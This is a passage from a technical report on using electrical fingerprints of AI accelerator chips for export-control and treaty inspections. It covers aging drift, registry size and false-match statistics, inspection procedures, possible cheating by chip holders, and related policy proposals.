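Recent work on AI chips suggests that the changes could be large. In *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an accelerator circuit in a 14-nanometer process. The simulated chip raises its supply voltage by 10 millivolts when its sensors detect that its paths have become too slow. Over ten simulated years, the supply voltage rose from 0.90 to 1.02 volts, and the threshold voltage of one type of transistor shifted by about 105 millivolts.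 The higher supply voltage also speeds up the aging it compensates for.

If a chip raises its voltage to compensate for aging, its paths return to nearly their original speed, so an inspector measuring speed would miss some of the wear. The higher voltage also changes power draw, leakage and emissions. An inspector who could set the voltage would have to choose between the enrollment voltage, at which the worn chip might make errors, and the new one, at which the old record no longer applies. It's unclear whether Nvidia's accelerators adjust for aging in this way.

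Xie and colleagues assume that all transistors of a type wear at the average rate, so their simulation gives only the common shift. To estimate the random part roughly, suppose the shift averages 100 millivolts and varies by 10 millivolts from one transistor to the next. The difference between two neighbors then changes by about 14 millivolts, compared with an original mismatch of 22 millivolts in the earlier Pelgrom example. In about 18 percent of such pairs, the other transistor would then have the higher threshold, which is a large change but would leave most of the fingerprint intact.

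The 14-nanometer memories point to a similar figure. Their 18 weeks at 75 °C count as about half a year at room temperature, but an accelerator that runs near 75 °C would age that much in 18 weeks. If errors grow with the fourth root of time, the distance from the original fingerprint would reach roughly 20 percent after five years. An inspector could still recognize the chip, because different chips would differ in 40 to 50 percent of their bits. Three years of heat and a reading at an unusual temperature might together increase the distance further, but nobody seems to have tested that combination on such a chip.

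The effect of wear on fingerprints from GPU timing races is harder to predict. Wear would not change which SMs are disabled, but if the readings depend on signals that arrive just before or after a clock tick, a little wear could change many readings at once.

### What each fingerprint has been through

| Fingerprint | Devices | Conditions and duration | Result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
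| Path delays in an encryption circuit | 45 Zynq FPGAs | −40 to 100 °C, supply voltage within 5% of normal | Under 1% of selected bits changed | Any accelerator |
| Drawing speed in a browser (2022 and 2026) | Consumer computers | 26 to 37 °C; over 130 days | No effect of temperature; slow decline over time | Data-center temperatures |
| Race to a shared counter (2026) | 24 H200s | 480 runs | 98.8% correct | Other temperatures, power cuts, transport, aging |
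| Map of memory delays (2026) | One RTX 5090 | Six hours at full load, median 62 °C | Almost no change | Reboots, a second card of the same model |
| SRAM start-up values (2012) | Seven memory types, 8 to 40 of each | −40 to 80 °C | At most 20.5% of bits changed | Aging |
| SRAM start-up values (2020) | 16 Arduino boards | Two years at room temperature | 2.97% of bits differed at the end | High temperatures |
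| SRAM start-up values (2025) | Two boards with 14 nm chips | 18 weeks at 75 °C | Under 13% of bits differed at the end | Longer periods, many chips |
| Rowhammer errors in main memory (2023) | 98 DDR4 modules | Ten days | No decline in accuracy | HBM, years of use |
| Leakage, speed and minimum voltage (2014) | 313 microprocessors | Burn-in | Wear was easy to detect | Whether each chip still matched its own record |
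| Processor power draw (2023) | 16 desktop PCs | Eight months | 28.5% correct, against 6.25% for guessing | Accelerators |
| Magnetic field (2021) | Up to ten devices for heat, one laptop for time | 43 to 90 °C; two days | No errors from heat | Changing clock speeds, years of use |

Only the SRAM rows cover lasting wear over months or years under controlled conditions. The drop in accuracy for power draw suggests that the other signals may also become less reliable with use. However, that drop may have had causes other than wear, such as changes in the rooms or the software.

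### Remedies and their costs

An inspector can reduce the effect of temperature by enrolling each chip at several temperatures and comparing a later reading with the closest record. An accelerator heats up under load, so a program that alternates heavy and light work could cover part of the temperature range without an oven. Enrollment takes longer because the chip has to settle at each temperature, and the extra records make a false match somewhat more likely.

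Enrolling after burn-in avoids the period of fastest wear. Under the fourth-root rule, a week of normal stress causes about a quarter of the five-year shift, and a year causes about two thirds. An accelerator that has worked in a data center for a year will therefore drift less after enrollment than a new one. The factory could stress new chips harder to save time, but that shortens their lives, and part of the BTI shift disappears during rest. Deliberate stress can also strengthen a fingerprint. Bhargava and Mai use hot-carrier damage to push the two halves of a purpose-built PUF circuit further apart, so that noise and temperature are less likely to change its output.

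Another remedy is to use only the most reliable features. One way to find strong SRAM cells is to store a value in each, lower the supply voltage in small steps, and record the voltage at which the cell loses the value. Santana-Andreo and colleagues did this for both values, and the 223 cells with the largest gap between the two voltages made no errors at any stage of their test. Choosing cells that took the same value at every power-up was less effective, because 91 of the 788 cells chosen this way became unstable right after the stress. But the voltage method leaves the inspector with about a quarter of the cells, and it requires control over the memory's supply voltage, which only the manufacturer could provide.

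Storing the inverse of the start-up pattern can reverse the drift. In the 14-nanometer simulation by Masoumian's team, this cut the share of cells that needed correction from 17.5 to 4.5 percent, and on the real chips the distance fell instead of rising. The memory has to be set aside, because a cache that holds an inverted fingerprint can't hold other data. The chip must also read its pattern and write back the inverse, which gives an attacker another place to look for the pattern.

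An inspector can compare two patterns without error correction if the threshold for a match is generous enough. Error correction is necessary if the chip has to produce exactly the same bits each time, for example to turn the pattern into a secret key. In a typical case, a chip with 12 percent of its bits wrong needs 992 cells to produce a 128-bit key that fails about once in a billion attempts (Masoumian et al., 2022).

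*DUFT* (2026), a design for small connected devices, shows how much storage these methods can take. Its list of unstable cells has one bit for every bit of memory, so 96 kilobytes of SRAM need a 96-kilobyte list. The correction data take another 2.0 kilobytes on one type of memory chip and 4.7 on another. Errors came in clusters, and on the second type the variance of the error count per block was about five times the mean. The two would be about equal if errors were independent, so a designer who assumed independence would provide too little correction.

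Finally, the inspector can replace the record at every visit. The chip then has to match last year's reading, so the comparison includes one year of wear instead of five. This is probably the easiest remedy for drift, but it weakens the link to the original chip. In the first example of this report, chip B was 22 units away from chip A and the threshold was 10. An operator who can alter the readings could move the record by about 7 units at each visit, and after three visits chip B would match. An operator with a large stock of spare chips might do the same by swapping in a slightly different one before each inspection.

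To limit this, the inspector would also keep the original record and set a maximum for the total change. Real wear tends to slow down over time, so a reading that drifts at a steady rate for years is suspicious, as is one that drifts differently from those of other accelerators with the same workload. The limit has to allow for wear on the most heavily used genuine chips, which also leaves a patient operator some room to exploit. More frequent visits would allow a tighter limit on the change between visits, but would require more downtime and staff.

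## How many chips can a fingerprint tell apart?

A single large data center can hold 100,000 accelerators of one model, far more than anyone has fingerprinted in an experiment. Tee and Happel worked with 24. Experiments in other fields are also much smaller than real deployments. *To See or Not to See* (2025), a review of device fingerprinting, found that studies of radio transmitters typically test tens to hundreds of devices.

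Accuracy falls as a registry grows, because every added record is another chance for an accidental match. In *Deep Complex Networks for Protocol-Agnostic Radio Frequency Device Fingerprinting in the Wild* (2019), a program matched about 82 percent of radio signals to the right transmitter when there were 100 transmitters, 72 percent when there were 500, and 62 percent when there were 1,000.

Das, Borisov and colleagues (2016), in *Smartphone Fingerprinting Via Motion Sensors*, tried to predict how far accuracy would fall as the number of phones grew. They collected readings from 610 phones, measured the distances between readings from the same phone and between readings from different phones, and fitted a curve to each set of distances. They then drew random distances from the two curves to simulate any number of phones. They predicted that a simple matching program that was right 54 percent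 of the time among about 500 real phones would be right 12 to 16 percent of the time among 100,000. Their best program scored 86 percent on the same 500, but its behavior was too hard to model. The simulation also assumes that all phones follow the same two curves, which Das and colleagues acknowledge is not exactly true.

### Checking one record or all of them

The false-match rate that an inspector can tolerate depends on the number of comparisons. Daugman (2023), in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, distinguishes three tasks in recognizing people by their eyes. For a registry of 100,000 chips they look like this:

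| Task | Comparisons | Expected false matches at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Expected false matches at a rate of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: is this chip A? | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| Identification: which record does this chip match? | 100,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Search for any two chips that look alike | About 5 billion | 5 million | 5 |

An inspector needs the last task if an operator might enroll one chip twice, at two sites and under two serial numbers. India faced the same problem when it enrolled 1.4 billion people for welfare payments, because some had a reason to register twice. Daugman derives the population N at which a false match somewhere becomes more likely than not, given a false-match rate f:

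N ≈ √(1.386 / f)

If the false match rate is 1 in 1,000 per pair, which is good for face recognition, a group of 38 people has about a 50% chance of containing at least one false match. For 100,000 chips to have the same chance, the rate has to be about 1 in 7 billion.

### How much information a feature provides

A feature is one number in a fingerprint, such as the delay of one path. If both the differences between chips and the reading errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the most information that one feature can provide is:

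bits = ½ × log₂(1 + B / W)

B is the variance between chips and W is the variance between readings of one chip. If the standard deviation between chips is three times that between readings of one chip, B / W is 9 and the feature provides ½ × log₂(10), or about 1.7 bits. A false-match rate of 1 in 7 billion requires about 33 bits, or some 20 independent features of this quality. Verification with a false-match rate of 1 percent requires fewer than 7 bits, or four features.

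These counts are a lower limit. If the inspector simply sets a distance threshold that accepts 95 percent of genuine readings, they need about 26 features to reach 1 in 7 billion, even with an error-free enrollment record.

Features provide less information in total when they vary together. Suppose two features each have a ratio of 9, and their differences between chips have a correlation of 0.9. Together they provide 2.6 bits instead of 3.3, because a chip with a high value on one usually has a high value on the other. Correlations leave the 2,048-bit iris codes that Daugman studied with only as much randomness as about 245 independent bits.

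In *Physical-Layer Fingerprint-Space Capacity Analysis for 100BASE-TX Devices in IIoT*, Zhang and Hu (2026) analyzed signals from 48 network cards, 16 each of three models, using a version of the formula that allows for such correlations. They estimated that the fingerprint could distinguish 244,000 cards. But when they enrolled the cards on two days and tested them on a third, a program misidentified 9 percent of the 48. The estimates ranked the three models in the same order as the program's accuracy on them, which was 98, 96 and 79 percent. Such estimates are therefore more useful for comparing fingerprints than for predicting how large a registry can be.

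The formula can be badly wrong when the differences between chips are not random in the way it assumes. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed memory reads from each of the 142 SMs on two L40 cards. The typical noise was 0.006 clock cycles, while delays for the same SM number typically differed by about 12 cycles between the cards. A program told the cards apart every time. By the formula, a few such features would distinguish billions of cards.

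The L40's die has 144 SMs. If the factory always switches off one adjacent pair, there are only 72 possible patterns. If the differences between fingerprints come from this pattern, a group of 11 cards would probably include two that match, and measuring more SMs or repeating the readings would not tell them apart. The H200 has up to 156 million possible patterns, or about 27 bits. Even if all of them were equally common, a registry of 100,000 H200s would contain about 32 pairs with the same pattern.

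SRAM start-up values look much better. Daugman estimates the number of independent bits from the distances between different eyes:

n = p × (1 − p) / σ²

Here p is the average share of bits that differ and σ is the standard deviation of that share. For the 130-nanometer memory that Schrijen and van der Leest tested, p is 45.1 percent and σ is 2.3 points, equivalent to about 470 independent bits. With the 28 percent threshold suggested earlier for that memory, the false-match rate would be below one in a trillion, low enough for any registry of accelerators.

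This extrapolates from at most 40 chips to events that no test of 40 chips could reveal. Daugman's predictions for eyes are better supported because the US standards institute, NIST, checked them with 1.2 trillion comparisons and found close agreement. No one seems to have tested chips on a similar scale.

### What a small test can establish

Twenty-four chips form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. Suppose an inspector sets a threshold and none of the pairs produces a false match. If the true false-match rate were 1.1 percent, this would happen about 5 percent of the time, so the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1.1 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of comparisons.

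Even this limit is too optimistic, because each chip appears in 23 pairs. A chip with an unusually average fingerprint might resemble many others, and a sample of 24 could easily miss one. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, recommend a method that accounts for this overlap between pairs. In the worst case, it counts only half as many comparisons as there are individuals, or 12 for 24 chips. Twelve comparisons without a false match only show that the false-match rate is below about 22 percent. The real limit is between 1 and 22 percent, depending on how unevenly the resemblances are distributed.

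Testing more chips helps quickly if the overlap is mild, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chips. With 245 chips there are 29,890 pairs, and a test with no false matches limits the false-match rate to about 1 in 10,000. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for password-free login, adopted the same minimum of 245 test subjects for fingerprint and face readers in 2017, according to the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

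Testers need to see errors to measure an error rate rather than only put an upper bound on it. Under the rule of 30 cited in NIST (2015), testers who have seen 30 independent errors can be 90 percent confident that the true rate is within 30 percent of the measured one.

### Choosing a look-alike

A false-match rate is the probability that a substitute picked at random matches a given chip's record, but a cheater can pick the best match from many spares. At a false-match rate of 1 percent, a pool of 100 spare chips contains at least one match for a given record with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. To keep that chance at 1 percent, the inspector needs a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 for a pool of 100 spares and 1 in a million for a pool of 10,000.

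The operator in the opening example, who declares 1,000 accelerators at each of two sites and sells half of them, has a pool of 1,000 remaining chips to use as stand-ins. Before the sale, the operator can run the fingerprinting program on all 2,000 chips and find which of the chips it will keep most resembles each one it will sell. At a false-match rate of 1 percent, each sold chip has about ten look-alikes in the pool. That is enough to find a different stand-in for nearly every sold chip, and the operator only has to swap the labels before the inspectors reach the second site. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 100 of the sold chips would have a look-alike.

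Unpredictable challenges would make this harder if chips that respond alike to one challenge often respond differently to another. Tee and Happel showed that changing the seed changes a GPU's fingerprint, but they did not test whether two GPUs with similar fingerprints under one seed also have similar fingerprints under another.

### Sampling a data center

An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If 1 percent of the chips in a data center are substitutes and the fingerprint always detects them, a random sample of 300 includes at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. The sample size needed depends on the share of substitutes and hardly at all on the size of the data center. If only 0.1 percent are substitutes, the inspector needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same probability.

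If the operator picks a look-alike for each record from 100 spares, 63 percent of the substitutes would pass, and the chance of catching at least one in the sample would drop from 95 to 67 percent.

An inspection program can also reject genuine chips. Tee and Happel's program picked the wrong GPU in 1.2 percent of single runs. If an inspection program rejected genuine chips at that rate, a sample of 300 would produce three or four false alarms on average, and 97 percent of honest operators would face at least one. In the data center with 1 percent substitutes, about three of the six or seven alarms would be real, and the inspector could not tell which ones from a single reading of each chip.

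Counting alarms does not solve this. If operators were accused only after eight or more alarms, about 3 percent of honest operators would be accused, but the cheating one would be caught only about a third of the time.

### Repeat readings and second signals

Rereading a chip after an alarm reduces false alarms but also gives a substituted chip another chance to match. If reading errors are independent, a genuine chip fails twice in a row only 0.014 percent of the time. The second reading can raise the false-match rate to almost 2 percent.

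Requiring both readings to match would not reliably solve that. Two chips look alike because their transistors or disabled units are similar, and they will be just as similar in the second reading. A second signal with a different physical cause can do better, because a chip that resembles the record in one respect is not especially likely to resemble it in the other. The table assumes that each signal has a false-match rate of 1 percent and a false-rejection rate of 1.2 percent per reading. It also assumes that all errors are independent, except that a second try may let in additional substitutes.

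| Rule for accepting a chip | False-match rate | Chance that 100 spares include a match | False-rejection rate | False alarms among 300 genuine chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, one reading | 1% | 63% | 1.2% | 3.6 |
| One signal, either of two readings matches | Up to 2% | Up to 87% | 0.014% | 0.04 |
| Two signals, one reading each, both match | 0.01% | 1% | 2.4% | 7.2 |
| Two signals, two tries at each, both match | Up to 0.04% | Up to 4% | 0.03% | 0.09 |

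Only the last rule substantially improves both error rates. Daugman uses the same idea to identify people. A person's left and right irises are almost completely independent, so requiring both to match lowers the false-match rate from about 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 10²⁰.

A chip's speed, clock frequency and power draw all depend partly on the average threshold voltage of the die, so a substitute that matches on one will probably match on the others. SRAM start-up values and die-wide leakage should be closer to independent, because start-up values depend on mismatch between neighboring transistors, while leakage depends on shifts that those transistors share.

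Averaging repeat readings is more efficient than accepting the better one. Averaging four independent readings cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises the ratio in the earlier example from 9 to 36 and the information per feature from 1.7 to 2.6 bits. With that averaging, 13 features could tell apart as many chips as 20 features read once.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Some errors shift every reading in a visit the same way, for example when the server runs hot that day or the probe sits a little to one side. Suppose a quarter of the variance W comes from such conditions. The ratio then cannot rise above 36 however many readings the inspector averages in one session, so averaging a thousand readings helps no more than averaging four independent ones.

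Zhang and Hu measured network cards with a half-meter cable on three days, rearranging the cable before the third. The estimated number of distinguishable cards was 1,630 using all three days, but 205,000 without the third. Leaving out either of the other days changed the estimate by a factor of 1.5 at most.

Accuracy in the browser study was also lower on later readings. Laor and colleagues identified volunteers' computers with 5 to 9 percent accuracy when they enrolled each device's first readings and tested on later ones. When they instead split the same readings at random, so that enrollment and test readings came from the same weeks, accuracy was 23 percent. They also enrolled more readings in the random split, which accounts for part of the gap.

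A changed setting also reduces accuracy more when the registry is larger. In *Bluetooth Fingerprint Identification Under Domain Shift Through Transient Phase Derivative* (2025), accuracy fell steadily as the number of devices grew from 6 to 31, and it fell faster the further the test channel was from the training channel.

Tee and Happel expect that larger populations will need more fingerprints at both enrollment and verification. Taking more fingerprints should work for errors that vary from run to run, but errors that vary from visit to visit require enrolling each chip in several sessions, preferably in different servers.

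### What a convincing trial would report

The international standard for testing biometric systems, ISO/IEC (2006), already covers test size, uncertainty and error curves, and much of it would carry over to chips. A trial on accelerators would need to report at least:

- **The number of chips of one model.** With 1,000 chips there are 499,500 pairs, so a clean result would limit the false-match rate to about 6 in a million if the overlap between pairs is mild.
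- **The manufacturing lots.** Chips from one wafer may be more alike than chips made a year apart, and a cheater could buy spares from the same lot. The trial should give the false-match rate within lots as well as between them.
- **The machines.** Each chip should be read in several servers, as in the card-swapping experiment described earlier.
- **The time between enrollment and test.** The gap should include power cuts, transport and months of normal work, and the test readings should all come from later sessions.
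- **The full error curves.** These give the false-match and false-rejection rates at every threshold, including for chips that were never enrolled. An inspector who fears look-alikes and one who fears false accusations would choose different thresholds.

Confidence intervals should account for the same chip appearing in many pairs. Fogliato and colleagues found that two resampling methods common in face recognition make the interval for the false-match rate too narrow.

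Bookkeeping mistakes also matter when errors are this rare. Daugman points out that if one person among N is enrolled under two names, the measured false-match rate cannot fall below about 2 / N², however good the method. Among 1,000 chips, that is 2 in a million. Researchers who rent GPUs from a cloud provider could easily receive the same card twice and count it as two, so they should record each card's serial number and UUID.

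NIST avoided the problem for eyes by comparing two groups of people who lived far apart, so that no one could be in both. Researchers could do the same by reading the fingerprints of 1,000 accelerators at each of two data centers on the same day. This would provide a million comparisons between different chips and mimic an operator trying to pass off one site's chips as the other's.

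## Could an inspector rely on a match?

An inspector's ability to rely on a match depends on who controls the machine that takes the reading. On the inspector's own test bench, a match would be strong evidence that a module contains the enrolled die. If the measurement program runs on the holder's server in another country, a match shows only that somebody sent the right answer. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a GPU fingerprint against a holder who was trying to fake one.

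### An inspection from start to finish

Nobody seems to have carried out such an inspection, so the procedure below is a sketch. It combines the challenge scheme that Tee and Happel propose with precautions against heat, wear and false alarms. The procedure depends on two clocks: the chip's clock generator, which sets the speed of the program, and the stopwatch that times the answer.

1. The manufacturer measures each chip after packaging. By then the factory has switched off the units it will not sell and has mounted the die, which strains the silicon slightly. The manufacturer controls the hardware, the software and the clock.
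2. The manufacturer or the inspectorate stores the readings with the chip's serial number, the seeds, and the temperature, voltage, clock speed and firmware version at the time. With eight runs per seed, as in the H200 test, 60 seeds take 23 minutes per chip and last five years at one a month. Only control of the database matters at this step, and a record is only as good as the party that made it.
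3. The inspector arrives and only then picks chips at random from the declared inventory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the same step for serial numbers and cites the dummy-server indictment as a warning that a holder can stage such checks. The holder still controls the servers, their software and their clock settings.
4. The holder's staff clear the workload from the chosen servers and unplug them from the network. The inspector starts each server from their own drive, fixes the chip's clock speed, and waits until the chip has rested and reached its enrollment temperature. The inspector now controls the operating system and driver. The holder still owns the server and could have altered its startup firmware, and Nvidia's firmware runs the chip's clock generator.
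5. The inspector's laptop sends enrolled seeds that nobody has yet used to challenge this chip. Control of the server and the chip's clock is the same as in step 4, but the stopwatch belongs to the inspector.
6. The laptop, which the inspector controls entirely, compares the answers with the record. The inspector tells the holder only whether the chip passed, because an exact distance would show a cheating holder how close a substitute came.
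7. The inspector repeats the test with new seeds and, if possible, with a signal that has a different physical cause, such as the magnetic field. The holder's server still powers the chip, but the probe and recorder are the inspector's.
8. The inspector resolves mismatches, which even an honest data center will usually produce. If the server allows it, the inspector installs a reference chip that they brought along and enrolled earlier. If that chip also fails, the server is probably at fault. If it passes, the inspector checks the repair records and moves the suspect module to a test bench, where they control the server, the software and the clock.

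### What a match shows in each setting

| Setting | What the holder controls | What a match shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote program on the holder's machine | Server, operating system, driver and network | Somebody could produce the enrolled chip's answer in the time allowed | Nobody has stored the answers, modeled the chip, or connected to it from elsewhere |
| Inspector's own software, on site | Server hardware and its startup firmware | The enrolled chip, or something that can answer for it, is in or connected to this machine today | The server contains no hidden connection or device, and the chip runs the manufacturer's firmware |
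| Inspector's test bench | The contents of the module | The module contains the enrolled die | Nobody has built an imitation into the module, and its firmware passes on true readings |

A remote check takes almost no effort, so an inspector could run it every week on every chip. An on-site check lets the inspector see the machine and unplug its cables, but the inspector's software still runs on the holder's hardware. A typical server also has a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that keeps working while the server is off. On a bench, the inspector can test the module outside the server. However, a match there does not show where the module was the day before, and the inspector has to watch or seal it on the way there and back.

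In every setting, a match identifies a die but does not show that the board, memory or firmware is unmodified. A genuine H100 die could sit on a repaired board, or run firmware that ignores a usage limit the holder had agreed to. Scher and Thiergart therefore list checking the identity and number of chips as a separate inspection task from checking for tampering. To check the firmware, the inspector would need a report of what the chip loaded at startup, signed with the chip's secret key.

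### How a match could mislead

A holder could record a chip's answers and replay them after the chip is gone, but unpredictable seeds make this hard. In the simplified program that Tee and Happel publish, the seed is an ordinary integer, which usually means 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. At 2.9 seconds per answer, one chip would need nearly 400 years to answer them all, and a month of recording would cover 0.02 percent of them.

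The inspector can only use seeds that somebody ran at enrollment, though. If the list of 60 seeds leaked, the holder could record the chip's responses to all of them in three minutes. The inspector has to keep the list secret for as long as the chip is in service or enroll new seeds at each visit, which carries the risk of gradual drift described earlier.

Tee and Happel tested part of this defense by running 16 seeds on 8 GPUs, and fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct. They did not test whether answers to many seeds would help someone predict the answer to a new one.

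Fresh seeds do not stop a relay, in which the genuine chip computes the answer somewhere else and a machine at the declared site passes it on. Tee and Happel would catch this by strictly limiting the response time, which includes both computing and the signal's travel. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each extra millisecond allowed for the round trip lets the chip be up to 150 kilometers farther away.

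Tee and Happel's program runs for 2.9 seconds, which is too long for a tight limit. If the running time varies by 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, the chip could be 4,350 kilometers farther away than it seems. Light needs 133 milliseconds to go to the far side of the Earth and back, less than 5 percent of the running time. They acknowledge that a holder might find a way to run the program faster and use the saved time to hide the distance. They do not report how much the running time varies.

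A program that ran for 3 milliseconds with 5 percent timing uncertainty could hide a relay only up to about 22 kilometers away, but it would also have far fewer rounds to identify the chip. An inspector on site can defend against a relay more simply by unplugging the network and looking for other connections.

Nobody knows what the readings measure, so it is unclear how hard it would be to imitate the chip with software or different hardware. A pattern of disabled SMs would be much easier to model than many independent differences between transistors. The time limit also gives an imitator's computer only three seconds to work.

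Tee and Happel want their program to resist imitation even by a holder who has the code and other GPUs' answers to the same seed, but they have not tested whether it does. They expect that showing this would take several rounds of red-teaming, in which skilled people try to break the scheme, and that Nvidia's knowledge of the chip would help. In the nearest published test, Ji and colleagues failed to fool their own system with replayed magnetic fields.

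Altered firmware could also falsify a reading, because it sits between the inspector's program and the circuits. The H100 checks Nvidia's signature on its main control firmware, so whoever holds the chip would first have to defeat that check. However, Nvidia could sign firmware that gives false readings, either by choice or because a government compelled it to. A rival state would take that possibility seriously. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security challenges facing verification features built into chips.

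Tee and Happel's last defense is to write many different fingerprinting programs and keep some of them secret. A holder who had learned to imitate the known programs would risk failing on a new one. So far they have published one program, and nobody has tested the idea. Each program needs its own enrollment reading from every chip, so inspectors would have to write the secret programs before the chips ship and trust the factory that runs them. Once a program has run on the holder's machine, the holder may have a copy, so inspectors could count on its secrecy only the first time they use it.

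### What the holder stands to lose

An on-site software check disrupts the holder least. If the inspector samples 300 chips in 300 different eight-accelerator servers, and each server is out of use for an hour, the holder loses 2,400 accelerator-hours. In a data center with 100,000 accelerators, that is 0.1 percent of one day's capacity. The loss is larger if a server drops out of a training run that spans thousands of accelerators, because the run may have to stop until a spare server takes over. The holder would therefore want advance warning, but the inspector would prefer not to give it.

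Taking a module to a bench is much more intrusive. In Nvidia's liquid-cooled Blackwell racks, which link 72 GPUs, staff would have to close the coolant connections, slide out a tray and remove the cold plate, then reassemble everything with fresh thermal paste. A leak or a bent connector could ruin expensive parts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. Any agreement would need to say who pays for breakage. The holder might also suspect that the inspector had altered the module while it was away. A bench inside the data center, with both sides watching, would ease that worry and shorten the interruption.

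The inspector's software raises a separate concern because it would run with full privileges on a machine that may have held valuable model weights. The holder would want to disconnect storage, wipe the server and read the code beforehand, but reading the code in advance would defeat the purpose of using undisclosed programs. As a compromise, the holder could inspect the code after the test, and the server would stay off the network until the holder had wiped it again.

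Power and electromagnetic readings can reveal what a chip is computing. Baker and colleagues propose power meters in AI data centers partly because the readings help show how much computing the chips do. A chip's holder would more readily accept a probe that recorded only while the inspector's program ran on an isolated server, though signals from neighboring machines could still leak in through the power supply.

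Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same problem. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), detailed radiation measurements contain so much information that a host can hardly prove they reveal no secrets. One answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and shows inspectors only the result. Both sides must then verify that the barrier works and has no hidden functions. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that authenticating inspection equipment remains an open problem in arms control, despite several field demonstrations. Both sides would need the same assurances about a sealed box that compares fingerprints and shows only "match" or "no match".

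In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write that states could see on-site inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. They expect willingness to accept inspections to depend on how much the states distrust one another and how seriously they take the risks of AI.

### What recent proposals say about chip identity

Most proposals for tracking accelerators rely on serial numbers or secret keys, and few discuss fingerprints. In a November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart rated "chip identity verification" as highly feasible and one to three years away, or between late 2025 and late 2027. They would base it on either a private key or a PUF, and they reject basic serial numbers as too easy to fake. They note that many AI chips already offer some version of it, but that its resistance to attack is unclear, so new or modified chips might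 be necessary. They did not estimate how long an intrinsic fingerprint would take.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists hard-to-spoof chip identifiers as an unsolved research problem. It suggests engraving an identifier during manufacturing or adding a PUF, but neither would help with chips already in use. Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and judges that a chip registry needs engineering but no fundamental research, while physical inspections are possible now. Ansari mentions PUFs as a possible way to identify chips in the registry, but notes that their security and feasibility need more research.

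Checking a chip's location depends on knowing which chip is responding. In the usual scheme, the chip uses its key to sign a random number from a trusted server. The response time limits how far away the chip can be, and using several servers narrows down the region. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such checks are two to four years away. A copied key would still defeat them.

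CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, recommends location checks of this kind, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It also warns that the location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Coauthor Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the team assessed five categories of methods, including inspections by mail and by video. Only physical inspections and response-time checks met all four of its criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks. Fingerprinting is not one of the five categories, but it could strengthen either of the two that met the criteria.

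The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would move US policy in the same direction by requiring companies to track advanced chips through facility inspections, company attestations or location signals. The semiconductor industry's trade group called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

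On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool with which customers prove the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that its records feed government audits. A registry of that size would make fingerprints easier to add, because Nvidia could run an enrollment program on chips that already contact its servers. But the fingerprints would be read remotely from machines that customers control, so a chip swapped before enrollment would enter the registry under the wrong identity.

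A strict treaty might need identity checks less often. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, and would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. Inspectors who are always in the building can see a chip leave, but they would still need to identify chips on arrival, after repairs, and whenever someone finds an undeclared stock.

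### Tags and seals in arms control

Arms control has dealt with the same kind of cheating for decades. NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* defines a tag as any applied feature or intrinsic characteristic that identifies a particular item, and a seal as a device that prevents undetected access. By these definitions, a chip's electrical fingerprint is an intrinsic tag.

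*Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) considers a treaty then proposed on conventional forces in Europe, which would limit more than 140,000 items in 21 countries, too many for inspectors to count. If every permitted item has a tag, the limit becomes a ban on untagged items, and one untagged tank proves a violation. Similarly, an inspector who found one accelerator that matched no record would not have to count the rest. But this would be harder to establish than a missing tag, because the inspector would have to search the whole registry of fingerprints and be confident that a poor match was not caused by the chip's age or heat.

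Simple tags have often been good enough. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that several treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia used serial numbers to help detect the diversion of missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks assemblies of nuclear fuel rods by serial number and uses harder-to-copy identifiers in its seals.

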